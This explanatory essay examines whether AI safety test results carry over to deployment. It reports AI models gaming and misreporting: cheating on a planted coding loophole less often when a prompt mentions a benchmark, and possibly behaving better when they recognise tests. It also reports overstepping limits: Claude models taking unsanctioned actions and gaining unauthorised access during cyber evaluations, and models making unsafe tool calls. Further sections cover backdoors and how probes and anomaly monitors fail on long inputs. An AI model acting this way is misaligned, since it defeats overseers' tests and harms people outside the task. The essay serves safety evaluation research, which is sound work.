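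The result follows partly from the method. The ranking selects neurons whose contributions differ between formats, so disabling them should produce a difference unless later layers compensate. The experiment shows that the difference holds for new requests and reaches the end of the network. It doesn't show that the difference changes refusals, because the researchers measured the harm signal, not whether the model refused.

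The pattern was less consistent for attention heads. In 8 of 28 comparisons, the heads selected for one format mattered more in the other. The neuron pattern also didn't appear in gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its neurons. The safest reading is that models use partly different neurons for the two formats to carry much the same information, which means the circuit changes but the algorithm could still be the same.

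### Restoring the signal

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, and compared what five models said in text with the tool calls they made. When given tools and an ordinary prompt, the models made unsafe calls for between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests they had refused in text.

They then measured a "refusal signal", which is close to Rodríguez and colleagues' "harm reading" because it is calculated from harmful and harmless requests. The signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call in all five.

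To find out whether the weaker signal causes the unsafe calls, they used an interchange intervention. They ran each harmful prompt with tools, but set the signal to its strength in the matching text prompt:

| Model | Refused in text, unsafe call with tools | Similarity of the signal's direction in text and with tools | Unsafe calls that restoring the signal prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 52% | 0.74 | 24% |
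| Mistral-7B | 29% | 0.77 | 20% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13% | 0.80 | 90% |
| Command R 7B | 10% | 0.39 | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23% | 0.21 | 13% |

The signal therefore has some causal influence, but in four models most of the unsafe calls remained. Gemma's 90% comes from only about 40 unsafe calls. In all five models, the intervention worked mostly by stopping the model from calling a tool. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe, so the signal seems to affect whether a model calls a tool much more than which call it makes.

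In Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, the signal's direction was similar in both formats, but its strength fell. This looks like reweighting or interference, with the same safety mechanism contributing less. In Command R and Llama, the direction was quite different, which makes a switch to a different mechanism more plausible but doesn't establish one. The unsafe calls that remained after the intervention might depend on other directions, layers or positions that it didn't change.

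The signal is also an imperfect measure of refusal. When Gupta and colleagues removed it from text prompts, three models refused less often, as expected, but Qwen and Gemma refused more often.

Safety reminders in the system prompt helped all five models. Compared with a neutral prompt, they cut the share of refused requests that led to unsafe calls from 25% to 3% in Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen.

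### Is a tool description irrelevant?

A tool description changes the possible consequences of the same request, so it is relevant in a way that a page of Shakespeare isn't. A model with tools could try to transfer stolen money, rather than only write about doing so. A change of mechanism could therefore be a sensible response.

The objection doesn't explain the direction of the change. If harmful actions become possible, a model has more reason to refuse, yet all eight models refused less. The extra information is relevant, but the models responded to it in the wrong way. One possible reason is that training on tool use teaches models to call tools whenever they can. Rodríguez and colleagues say they can't determine from their experiments whether the gap comes from this training, safety training or some other stage. Whatever the cause, safety teams can't assume that a refusal rate measured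 in conversation carries over to tools.

The objection limits what these studies show about irrelevant context. Gupta and colleagues changed the wording of the request along with the tools, so they can't attribute the effect to the tools alone. Rodríguez and colleagues kept the wording the same, but every set of tools they showed a model included the ones it needed for the harmful request. A cleaner test would show only tools that are useless for the request, such as a weather lookup when the request is to commit fraud. If models still refused less often, the possible consequences couldn't be the reason.

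## What does a passed safety test show about deployment?

A passed safety test shows that a model behaved safely on the prompts in the test. In ordinary use after release, the model receives longer and messier prompts and works with other formats and tools. A developer needs further assumptions to conclude that the model will be safe there too, and those assumptions can be false if the model's internal mechanism changes with context.

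### From test to deployment

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The model behaved safely on the test prompts.
2. A particular mechanism produced that behaviour, such as one that recognises harmful requests and triggers a refusal.
3. The same mechanism controls the model's behaviour in deployment.
4. The mechanism works as reliably on deployment prompts as it did on test prompts.

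If all four are true, the model will behave safely in deployment.

The test result supports only the first premise. The third is false if the mechanism is context-dependent and a long document or a set of tools makes the model switch to another one, because the mechanism that passed the test no longer controls the model's behavior. Reweighting can also make the third premise false, because other mechanisms may outweigh the tested one even though it still contributes. Interference leaves the third premise true but makes the fourth false, because the same mechanism is now less reliable.

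The second premise can also be false. A model might pass because it recognises the test, or because its training included very similar prompts. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment tests that companies report.

A developer can estimate how often a model will fail in deployment, without assuming anything about its mechanisms, by testing it on a random sample of the prompts it will receive there. A test that uses only short, clean prompts doesn't provide this estimate, because those prompts aren't a random sample of the ones in deployment.

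### A thousand clean prompts

Suppose a model answers a thousand clean prompts without a failure. If its failure rate on such prompts is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^1000. This is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. As a rule of thumb, n prompts without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate.

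The bound applies only to prompts like those in the test. Suppose that a fifth of the prompts in deployment are long and cluttered, and that the model fails on 5% of them. The overall failure rate is then

0.8 × (at most 0.3%) + 0.2 × 5% = at most 0.24% + 1% = between 1% and 1.24%

The long prompts alone cause 10,000 failures in every million requests, which is more than three times the bound for the whole million. Testing more clean prompts wouldn't help. If 10,000 clean prompts produced no failures, the bound would fall to 0.03%, but the overall failure rate would still be at least 1%.

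The 5% is invented for the example. It isn't an extravagant figure, given how far refusal rates fell when researchers gave models tools.

Even for clean prompts, the bound holds only if the prompts are independent, and test writers often produce many versions of the same situation. If the thousand prompts were 20 versions each of 50 situations, and the model treated all versions of a situation alike, the test would contain only 50 independent results and the bound would be about 6%.

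### Claims about behaviour and claims about mechanisms

The claim that a model refused all 1,000 harmful requests describes observed behaviour, while the claim that it refuses because particular components detect harm and trigger a refusal describes a mechanism. These claims can fail to carry over to deployment for different reasons.

The behavioural claim needs no theory of what happens inside the model, but it covers only the kinds of prompt in the test. It doesn't carry over to deployment if the prompts there are different, or if people start using the model in new ways after release. It can also be wrong even for the tested prompts if the scoring misses some failures, such as unsafe tool calls.

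A claim about a mechanism can apply to untested prompts, as in the example of the program that doubles numbers by addition. But researchers usually identify mechanisms on short prompts, and a prediction about a long prompt holds only if the mechanism still runs there and has the same influence on the output.

Finding the same internal signal in a safety test and in deployment doesn't show that the model will behave the same way in both. When Rodríguez and colleagues gave models tools, the models refused less often, even though the harm signal was still readable. A safety team that checked only for the signal could have wrongly concluded that the models would refuse as often with tools as without them.

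### A probe that detects layout

The context in a prompt can include signs that the prompt comes from a test. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use "evaluation awareness". If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its score will make it look safer than it is.

Researchers can look for evaluation awareness by training a probe to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' requests. But the two differ in layout as well as purpose, because benchmark questions tend to follow rigid templates and users write freely. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the effects of layout and purpose in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

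The experiment used four sets of prompts. The first two were the usual benchmark questions and real requests to a chatbot. For the third, another model rewrote suitable user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The fourth represented informal tests and consisted of opening lines from a test of reasoning about dialogues.

Devbunova trained one probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and unaltered user requests. A second probe learned from all four sets, so that layout no longer gave away the purpose. The table shows the share of each set that the probes labelled as tests:

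| Prompts | Purpose | Layout | Usual training | Training on all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of test dialogues | Test | Free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | Ordinary use | Free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe relied almost entirely on layout. It labelled 94.5% of the user requests rewritten with a template as tests and missed every informally written test. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training sets. A formal tone can't explain it either, because the probe labelled almost none of the user requests as tests when they were rewritten in academic language without a template.

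The second probe's 7.2% suggests that the internal states contain information about more than layout, but doesn't prove they represent a prompt's purpose. Devbunova tested this probe on new prompts from the same four sets, so the probe could have learned to recognise the sets by other features, such as the rewriting model's style. The informal tests are also a rough stand-in, as Devbunova acknowledges. An opening line from a dialogue is hardly a test by itself, and these lines were shorter than the other prompts.

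AdvBench and HarmBench are two standard collections of harmful requests. Neither probe labelled any of 920 prompts from them as a test. A safety team using either probe to check whether a model recognises safety tests would therefore conclude that it does not, and might be wrong.

This model's internal activity differs between tests and ordinary use, largely because the two are laid out differently. Devbunova didn't measure behaviour, so the experiment gives no evidence that the model acts differently in a test, let alone that it does so because it has recognised the test.

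### Recognising a test and acting differently

Two later studies tested more models and also measured what the models write. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) asked 37 open models whether conversations came from a test or from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans, and 24 of the 37 models did better than chance.

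Much of this ability also depended on layout. The best score on Devbunova's four sets of prompts was only 0.622. The score of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 because the model classified prompts in benchmark format as tests, whatever their purpose.

What a model represents internally is also a poor guide to what it writes about being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, calculated a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an evaluator. In each of six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the direction helped to separate real conversations from benchmark prompts, with a score above 0.7 at the best layer. (Those prompts differed in layout and subject too, so the problem that Devbunova identified may affect this result.)

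The same models rarely mentioned that they might be in a test. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers per model to prompts from an honesty test, and at least 93.9% of the answers contained no written sign that the model suspected a test. The internal reading barely predicted which answers contained such signs. Its correlation with them was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was no better than a random direction's. Searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests could therefore miss most of what its internal states contain.

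The evidence that recognising a test changes a model's safety behaviour is mixed. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different framings. Without any framing, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests on average. They complied with 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real, and 13.2% when it said a grader would assess the response. A simpler explanation is that any reminder that the answer matters makes these models more careful. If they were behaving better only because of the test, mentioning a grader should have reduced compliance more than describing the situation as real.

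Framing a request as hypothetical had the opposite effect in some models, raising compliance by 30 percentage points in Qwen2-7B. In a closer study of one small reasoning model, the hypothetical framing lowered outright refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%, but compliance barely changed (11.2% to 11.4%) because most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers. Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing showed a statistically significant change.

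These experiments changed only the prompt, so they don't show that recognising a test caused the differences. Heidari and colleagues came closer to testing for a cause by adding their direction to the internal states of four models. Pushing the states towards the "evaluator" side made three of the models write more about being in a test. But the researchers measured what the models wrote about tests, not whether the models behaved safely. Nayan and colleagues also changed internal states, mainly in small Gemma 3 models. Their changes affected results on three tasks, while random changes had no such effect.

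According to Devbunova, Hua and colleagues deliberately trained a model to behave differently in tests, then found that removing a direction suppressed the difference. This is the clearest causal case, but it shows only that a model can work this way, not that ordinary training produces such models.

Different measures of test awareness rank models differently. Nayan and colleagues calculated 15 correlations between the measures, and only one was significant. Models that were better at spotting tests tended to be worse at resisting changes of framing (a correlation of −0.79), which is consistent with recognition affecting behaviour.

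### Signs in the newest models

In November 2026, peralice, a user of the forum LessWrong, found a larger effect in Claude Fable 5.2 (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Given a programming environment with a planted opportunity to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line to the start of the prompt, which described the environment as part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour, lowered the rate to 7%. In the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

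Because only that line changed, it must have caused the drop. But the line may have hinted that cheating was unwelcome rather than revealed that the task was a test. peralice calls the results very tentative, and tried only the line that had seemed most telling in earlier work. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a separate programming task whose weaknesses were accidental. If that pattern holds more widely, a low rate of cheating in tests with planted weaknesses would be weak evidence of how a model behaves on tasks with accidental ones.

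In Anthropic's safety audits, a reviewer examines transcripts with interpretability tools, and a judge model scores how far awareness of being tested shaped what the audited model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10, the level at which the interpretability readings link the awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the audit results up or down, or by how much.

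The same uncertainty has already led two organisations to interpret one set of tests differently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills in a simulated network with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Newer models showed much less of this behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test.

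Both organisations accept that the newer models behaved better in the test, but they disagree about why, and the forecast for deployment depends on the reason. An improvement from training might carry over to real use, but caution that depends on recognising a test would disappear whenever real use didn't look like one.

Mistaking a real situation for a test can also do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet, so their actions had real consequences.

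### What developers and reviewers conclude

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explicitly reasons from tests to deployment. It treats pervasive misalignment separately from context-dependent misalignment, and argues that the expected harm from severe, undiscovered context-dependent misalignment is low. The limitations it lists include that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than expected.

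Besides its test results, the company cites its safeguards, which include monitoring how its own staff use the models. It argues that these safeguards would probably prevent such misalignment from causing a catastrophe. If so, a failure of the third premise would be dangerous but not necessarily catastrophic.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.

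This reasoning largely avoids the problem of transfer, because a model that isn't capable of causing a catastrophe can't cause one in any context, however its safety mechanisms change. But the argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and the case for safety then has to rely more on tests. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed the argument without running new tests on the models.

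Developers sometimes revise their conclusions when behaviour elsewhere contradicts them. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

Heidari and colleagues cite a case from one of Anthropic's documents in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment. The model had mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

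### Would realistic tests be enough?

The problem is arguably less serious than all this makes it sound. Average scores often drop little, even with thousands of tokens of nonsense in the prompt. Models also use some of the same components, such as the shared task heads, in different formats, so a mechanism found in one format may well operate in another.

More importantly, a developer may not need to know the mechanism. In the worked example, the test missed the problem because it contained no long prompts. A thousand random deployment prompts would include about 200 long ones. With an overall failure rate of at least 1%, the chance that none of the thousand would fail is less than 1 in 20,000. Even a test of 60 long prompts would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. For common failures in common contexts, realistic testing is simpler than interpretability research and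 gives a more direct answer.

Testing with real user prompts works less well before a model's release, because nobody has sent it any yet. Developers can reuse prompts sent to an earlier model, but people may give a more capable model longer tasks and more tools. The test also has to be hard for the model to distinguish from real use. Replaying a real request in a simulated environment preserves the wording, but the simulation may add new signs of a test.

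Rare failures are harder still to rule out, because the number of prompts needed grows as the failure rate shrinks. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million requests, a developer would need about three million independent, representative prompts without a failure. Testing each type of prompt separately also increases the number needed. Ten kinds of surrounding text, five lengths, four formats and ten sets of tools make 2,000 combinations. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% in each combination would take 3,000 prompts per combination, or six million in total.

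Anthropic first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the four incidents described above, or about one in 47,000. A random sample of 1,000 of those transcripts would have had only about a 2% chance of including any of the three. The one-in-47,000 rate is rough because the scan missed some evaluations in which Claude also had internet access, including the one with the fourth incident. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious.

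Understanding the mechanism would help most with failures like these, because testers could use it to decide where to look. Suppose a particular combination of a long document and a tool appears in one request in 10,000 and disables a model's refusals half the time. The overall failure rate is one in 20,000, so a service with ten million requests a day would have 500 failures a day. Testers sampling at random would need about 60,000 prompts for a 95% chance of finding one failure. If they knew which combination weakens the mechanism, five prompts containing it would give them at least the same chance.

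## How can a change of internal strategy be detected?

The right method depends on how much access a tester has to the model. The more revealing methods take more work, and outsiders can't use them on a model whose weights are private.

### Comparing answers

A tester who can see only the model's outputs asks each question many times with the padding and many times without it, and compares accuracy question by question. The tester then subtracts the noise floor, the difference that chance alone would produce, as Zhang and colleagues did when measuring instability.

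This comparison catches gains and losses that cancel out in an average score. It also takes fairly little compute, since 500 questions with 20 attempts in each condition require 20,000 answers. But 20 attempts give little information about any single question. If a model gets a question right half the time, about 200 attempts per condition are needed for a 10-point change to be twice its standard deviation. The tester can save money by repeating only the questions that changed most. The second round must use only new attempts, because luck helped make those questions stand out in the first round, and reusing those attempts would inflate the result.

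The comparison misses any change of mechanism that leaves the answers the same, but follow-up questions can sometimes reveal one. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) points out that two prompts can lead a model to the same next token for incompatible reasons, and that the difference may appear only when the model later has to compare, verify or invert what it worked out. For example, a tester could ask which customer placed an order, then ask which order that customer placed. If padding leaves the first answer right but makes the second one wrong, the model may have found the first in a different way. The second question might also just be harder in a long prompt, so this result is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove that the mechanism changed.

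### Restarting the same reasoning

If the model writes out its reasoning, the tester can compare traces with and without padding: how long they are, how much of each comes after the first candidate answer, and how often the model reconsiders. These comparisons can show whether the model checks its work less when padding is present, but not whether the padding directly suppresses checking.

The tester can find that out by repeating the resampling test from *Reasoning Shift*, in which the model continues the same partial trace with and without the padding, and comparing how often it stops in each case. A full version would take some traces written with the padding and some written without it, then continue each one both ways. This would separate the effect of the padding from the effect of what the model has already written.

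A single cut may miss the effect of padding if that effect occurs earlier in the trace. Cutting each trace at several points reduces this risk and takes little compute, because each continuation is short. With 100 traces, five cuts per trace, and 20 continuations per cut in each of two conditions, the model writes 20,000 continuations, or about 1.3 million tokens at 64 tokens each. It also has to process the padding.

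The test requires a model whose reasoning the tester can read, cut and restart. It also misses computation that the model never writes down, and it can't show which internal components caused a change.

### Testing circuits and rival mechanisms

With access to the weights, a tester can search for one circuit on clean prompts and another on padded prompts, then test each circuit on both. If the clean circuit explains the model's behavior on the clean prompts but not on the padded ones, the padding may have brought other components into use. Repeating the search on separate halves of the clean prompts shows how much circuits differ even without padding. As the comparisons between formats showed, a circuit can also fail to transfer because the search was poor.

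To disable connections outside the circuit, the tester replaces their values with neutral ones. A sensible choice is their values from a run with the same padding but a different question. If the values came from a short prompt, the test could not separate the effect of disabling the connections from the effect of removing the padding.

The amount of computation needed depends on how the tester measures each connection's importance. Llama-3.1-8B has roughly a million connections in this kind of analysis, so disabling them one at a time would take about a million runs per prompt. Researchers usually use a faster but less accurate estimate based on gradients, which measure how much a small change in each internal value would change the output. In GPT-2, this estimate made some circuits look more different than they were.

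Even an accurate comparison of circuits can miss a change in how much the model relies on each mechanism within the circuit, or a change in what a head does. Interchange interventions can catch these changes if each candidate mechanism would produce a different answer. Running them with and without padding, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did with filler sentences, shows whether each mechanism's share of the answers changes.

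The hardest part of this method is the research needed to identify the candidate mechanisms. The method can't identify a mechanism that nobody has thought of, but a growing share of answers that fit none of the candidates would suggest that the model is using one.

### Grouping prompts by the connections they use

When nobody has a good hypothesis about the mechanisms, the prompts themselves may suggest one. Rai and colleagues developed a method that groups prompts by which connections matter for them, before searching for any circuit. It works as follows:

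1. For each prompt, estimate how much every connection affects the answer. This gives a list of about 10,000 numbers for GPT-2 small and about a million for Llama-3.1-8B.
2. Rank the connections by the size of their effect, ignoring its sign, and keep the smallest set that accounts for 99% of the total. Replace the numbers for these connections with 1 and all the others with 0.
3. Compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the lists differ most.
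4. Sort the prompts into K groups with k-means, which places K centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.
5. Search for a separate circuit in each group, using any existing method.
6. Test every circuit on new prompts to see which ones it explains.

Suppose four connections have effects of 0.6, 0.395, 0.004 and 0.001 on one prompt. The first two account for 99.5% of the total, so the list becomes 1, 1, 0, 0. If the model relied on the last two connections instead for another prompt, the list would become 0, 0, 1, 1, and the method would probably put that prompt in a different group.

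Rai and colleagues chose K, the number of groups, using the gap statistic, which compares how tight the groups are with how tight they would be in data without real groups. This method produced too many groups when all the prompts came from one task, so in that case they set K to the number of versions they had mixed.

In all three mixtures of two different tasks, the method formed groups that each contained prompts from only one task, though it had no task labels. In GPT-2, the circuits for repeated sequences were highly faithful on sequence prompts and scored near zero on almost all the name prompts, and the circuits for names did the reverse. However, the method divided those two tasks into seven groups, so the number of groups does not measure the number of mechanisms.

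Within a single task, the results were weaker. The best test cases were the seven pairs of versions in which neither version's circuit had transferred to the other. The method separated the two versions in all seven, placing 100% of the prompts for the name task and 87% to 99% for the box task in groups dominated by one version, compared with 50% for random groups. But the circuits found in those groups divided clearly between the versions in only four of the seven pairs, and less clearly in a fifth. Circuits from random groups showed such a division in two pairs. For pairs where at least one circuit had transferred, the method was not consistently better than a random split.

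Rai and colleagues warn that the groups are hypotheses about mechanisms, not proof of them. The method relies on estimates of each connection's effect and on choices, such as K, that can change the groups. They also leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group, which a monitor in deployment would have to do.

They didn't test padding, but the method would suit it. A tester could mix unlabeled clean and padded prompts and check whether the groups separate the two kinds. If they did, that would suggest a change of strategy, which the tester could check with interchange interventions. If the padded prompts were spread evenly across the groups, a complete switch would be less likely, though a small reweighting could still go unnoticed.

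### Why a probe can fail on long inputs

The methods so far compare sets of test prompts, but a developer may also want to monitor a model in use. Probes are attractive for this because they use internal states the model has already computed. In *Undercurrent*, Khatri (2026), whose company develops software for running probes on live models, measured how much time probes add when GPT-2 runs on a laptop. Eight small neural-network probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, about 2.7% of the time GPT-2 took to produce each token. Khatri gives no figures for the graphics processors that run large models, and warns that probes can perform worse when prompts or templates change.

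Google DeepMind encountered this problem with long inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the internal states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs, then tested them on harmful requests surrounded by large amounts of ordinary code. The test also included long harmless prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

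A simple probe gives every token a score and takes the average. Suppose one token scores 5 and all the others score 0. The maximum score is 5 however long the input is, but the average falls from 5/10 = 0.5 in an input of ten tokens to 5/10,000 = 0.0005 in an input of 10,000. A threshold on the average that works for the short input will therefore miss the long one.

An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem important, but a long enough context still dilutes their signal. Suppose a harmful token scores 5, every other token scores 0, and the harmful token gets 100 times the weight of an ordinary one. The weighted average is 500/109, or about 4.6, in ten tokens, but only 500/10,099, or about 0.05, in 10,000 tokens.

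Taking the maximum has the opposite weakness, because a longer input contains more tokens that could score highly by accident. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It calculates a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest one, so the rest of the input can't dilute a harmful passage and a single odd token has less influence. The measured error rates fit this explanation:

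| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, using maximums instead | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
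| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Training on long inputs also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The internal states for inputs of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the processors' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. The selected probe did almost as well without any long training inputs.

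The selected probe also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those that another model had rewritten as part of a story. Kramár and colleagues got better results by using a probe for the clear cases and sending the uncertain ones to a language model. The combination had a lower error rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error rates were highly uncertain. Google has since used probes based on this work in Gemini.

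These failures don't show that long inputs changed Gemini's mechanism, because a drop in a probe's reading can come from the probe's design. In the worked example, the internal state at the harmful token is the same in both inputs, and only the probe's average changes. The probes for test awareness have a similar problem, since they could respond to layout instead of purpose. A tester should check individual tokens' scores before concluding that a mechanism has weakened.

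### Flagging unusual reasons

A probe tests for a property that someone has defined in advance. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead aims to flag any output that a model produced for an unusual internal reason, even if no one has specified that reason beforehand.

The idea comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which describes work by Paul Christiano and Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. In their example, a model predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. Normally it predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason. A detector would learn the normal reason from trusted examples and check whether that reason also explains each new prediction.

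Detecting a change of internal strategy is different from detecting unusual inputs, because a model can process a strange input normally and can also change how it processes an ordinary one. A detector that flags every long or messy prompt would flag padded prompts whether or not the padding changed the model's mechanism.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested the idea on models they had trained to use two methods. The models answered correctly when a prompt contained one of a set of names like "Alice", and used a faulty rule when it contained a name like "Bob". The detectors learned what was normal from easy "Alice" questions, then had to pick out the "Bob" cases among harder questions with new names.

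Each detector's score is the chance that it rates a random "Bob" case as more unusual than a random "Alice" case, so guessing scores 0.5. Among detectors given only trusted examples, the best averaged 0.85 in Mistral 7B and 0.76 in Llama 3.1 8B. Detection was often nearly perfect on arithmetic, but in Llama it was close to chance on several other tasks. A detector that used only outputs, measuring how much the answers changed when the question was rephrased, scored 0.51.

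Most detectors did about as well when the correct method and the faulty rule gave the same answer as when they gave different answers. Mistral's best detector scored 0.86 when the answers agreed and 0.84 when they differed. This is encouraging for detecting the effects of padding, which may change the mechanism without changing the answer. But the detectors may have partly detected the type of name instead of the method. In an earlier version with only two names, detection was easier on most tasks, which suggests that those detectors relied on the name.

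Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid comparing internal states. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each one affects the model's loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts a given answer. If two answers depend on the same machinery, the same changes should help or harm both. The score for a new prompt x is

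score(x) = average over trusted examples z of corr(loss on z, loss on x)

The method computes the correlation across the changed versions of the model. It calculates the loss on x using the original model's answer, so it doesn't require the correct answer. A low score suggests an unusual mechanism.

They tested the method on language models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off. On the same scale, where 0.5 is guessing, the method scored at least 0.98 for every backdoor in models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. In one model, where the trigger was a biography that implied the user was a software engineer, the method scored 0.98, while the four methods based on internal states scored between 0.45 and 0.76.

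Padding is harder to detect this way than a backdoor. The backdoored language models gave a fixed, hostile reply whenever the trigger was present, so their outputs changed as well as their mechanisms. If padding only reweights normal mechanisms, the new answer will still depend on many of the same mechanisms as the trusted answers, and its score may stay high. The method also separated unusual images from ordinary ones, so it might flag a padded prompt just for being unusual. It takes more compute than a probe because it has to run many altered versions of the model, and Keenan and colleagues suggest using it only to confirm cases flagged by a monitor that needs less compute. It also needs examples in which the tester trusts the mechanism as well as the answer.

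ARC is still far from its original goal of a general method. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is "mostly on the back burner" while the group works on explaining why models perform well. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the group's executive director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete.

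### But internal states always change

Any change to a prompt changes a model's internal states, so a difference in those states between clean and padded prompts may not reflect a change of strategy. *When Correct Decisions Hide Internal Stress* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, notes that different image captions should lead to different internal states even when the model makes the same decision. It therefore compares the change in internal states with matched and random controls.

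A convincing claim that padding changes a model's strategy needs a causal test, such as an interchange intervention, because internal states can change a lot in directions that don't affect the answer. It also needs a control, which is a prompt change that shifts the internal states about as much but shouldn't make the model switch methods. One possible control is to replace the names in a question with other common names. Neutral filler of the same length is a good control for claims about the padding's content, but not about its length, because the filler adds the same length.

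In the program with a table of doubles and an adding routine, suppose that corrupting the table entry for 7 changes the answer from 14 to 15 in 90% of clean runs, 88% of runs with a reworded question (the control) and 40% of padded runs. Padding has reduced the table's influence by 50 percentage points, compared with 2 for rewording. If the reworded question had also given 40%, the test would be sensitive to any change in the prompt, and the tester couldn't attribute the drop to the padding.

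A detector that uses internal states should also outperform simpler predictors that don't. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) trains a probe to predict when a model's answers to physics questions are sensitive to a shortcut, and compares it with eight predictors that use no hidden states. One of them combines measurements such as answer probability and prompt length. If prompt length alone predicts which answers will change at least as well as a detector does, the detector's accuracy is not evidence of a mechanism.

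### A practical procedure

A team with full access to a model could combine these methods, starting with the cheapest:

1. Write three versions of each test question: clean, padded and control. Use several kinds and lengths of padding, because different ones affect different questions.
2. Sample about 20 answers to each version and compare them question by question against the noise floor. Repeat the questions that changed most, using fresh samples.
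3. If the model reasons in writing, continue the same partial traces with and without the padding.
4. Choose questions to examine internally. Include some that the model always gets right without padding and usually gets wrong with it, and some whose answers never change.
5. Group the prompts by which connections matter for them, find a circuit for each group, and test it on the others. Use the results to write down rival mechanisms.
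6. Run interchange interventions for which the rivals predict different answers, with all three versions of each question.
7. Repeat the interventions on questions and padding that played no part in the earlier steps.

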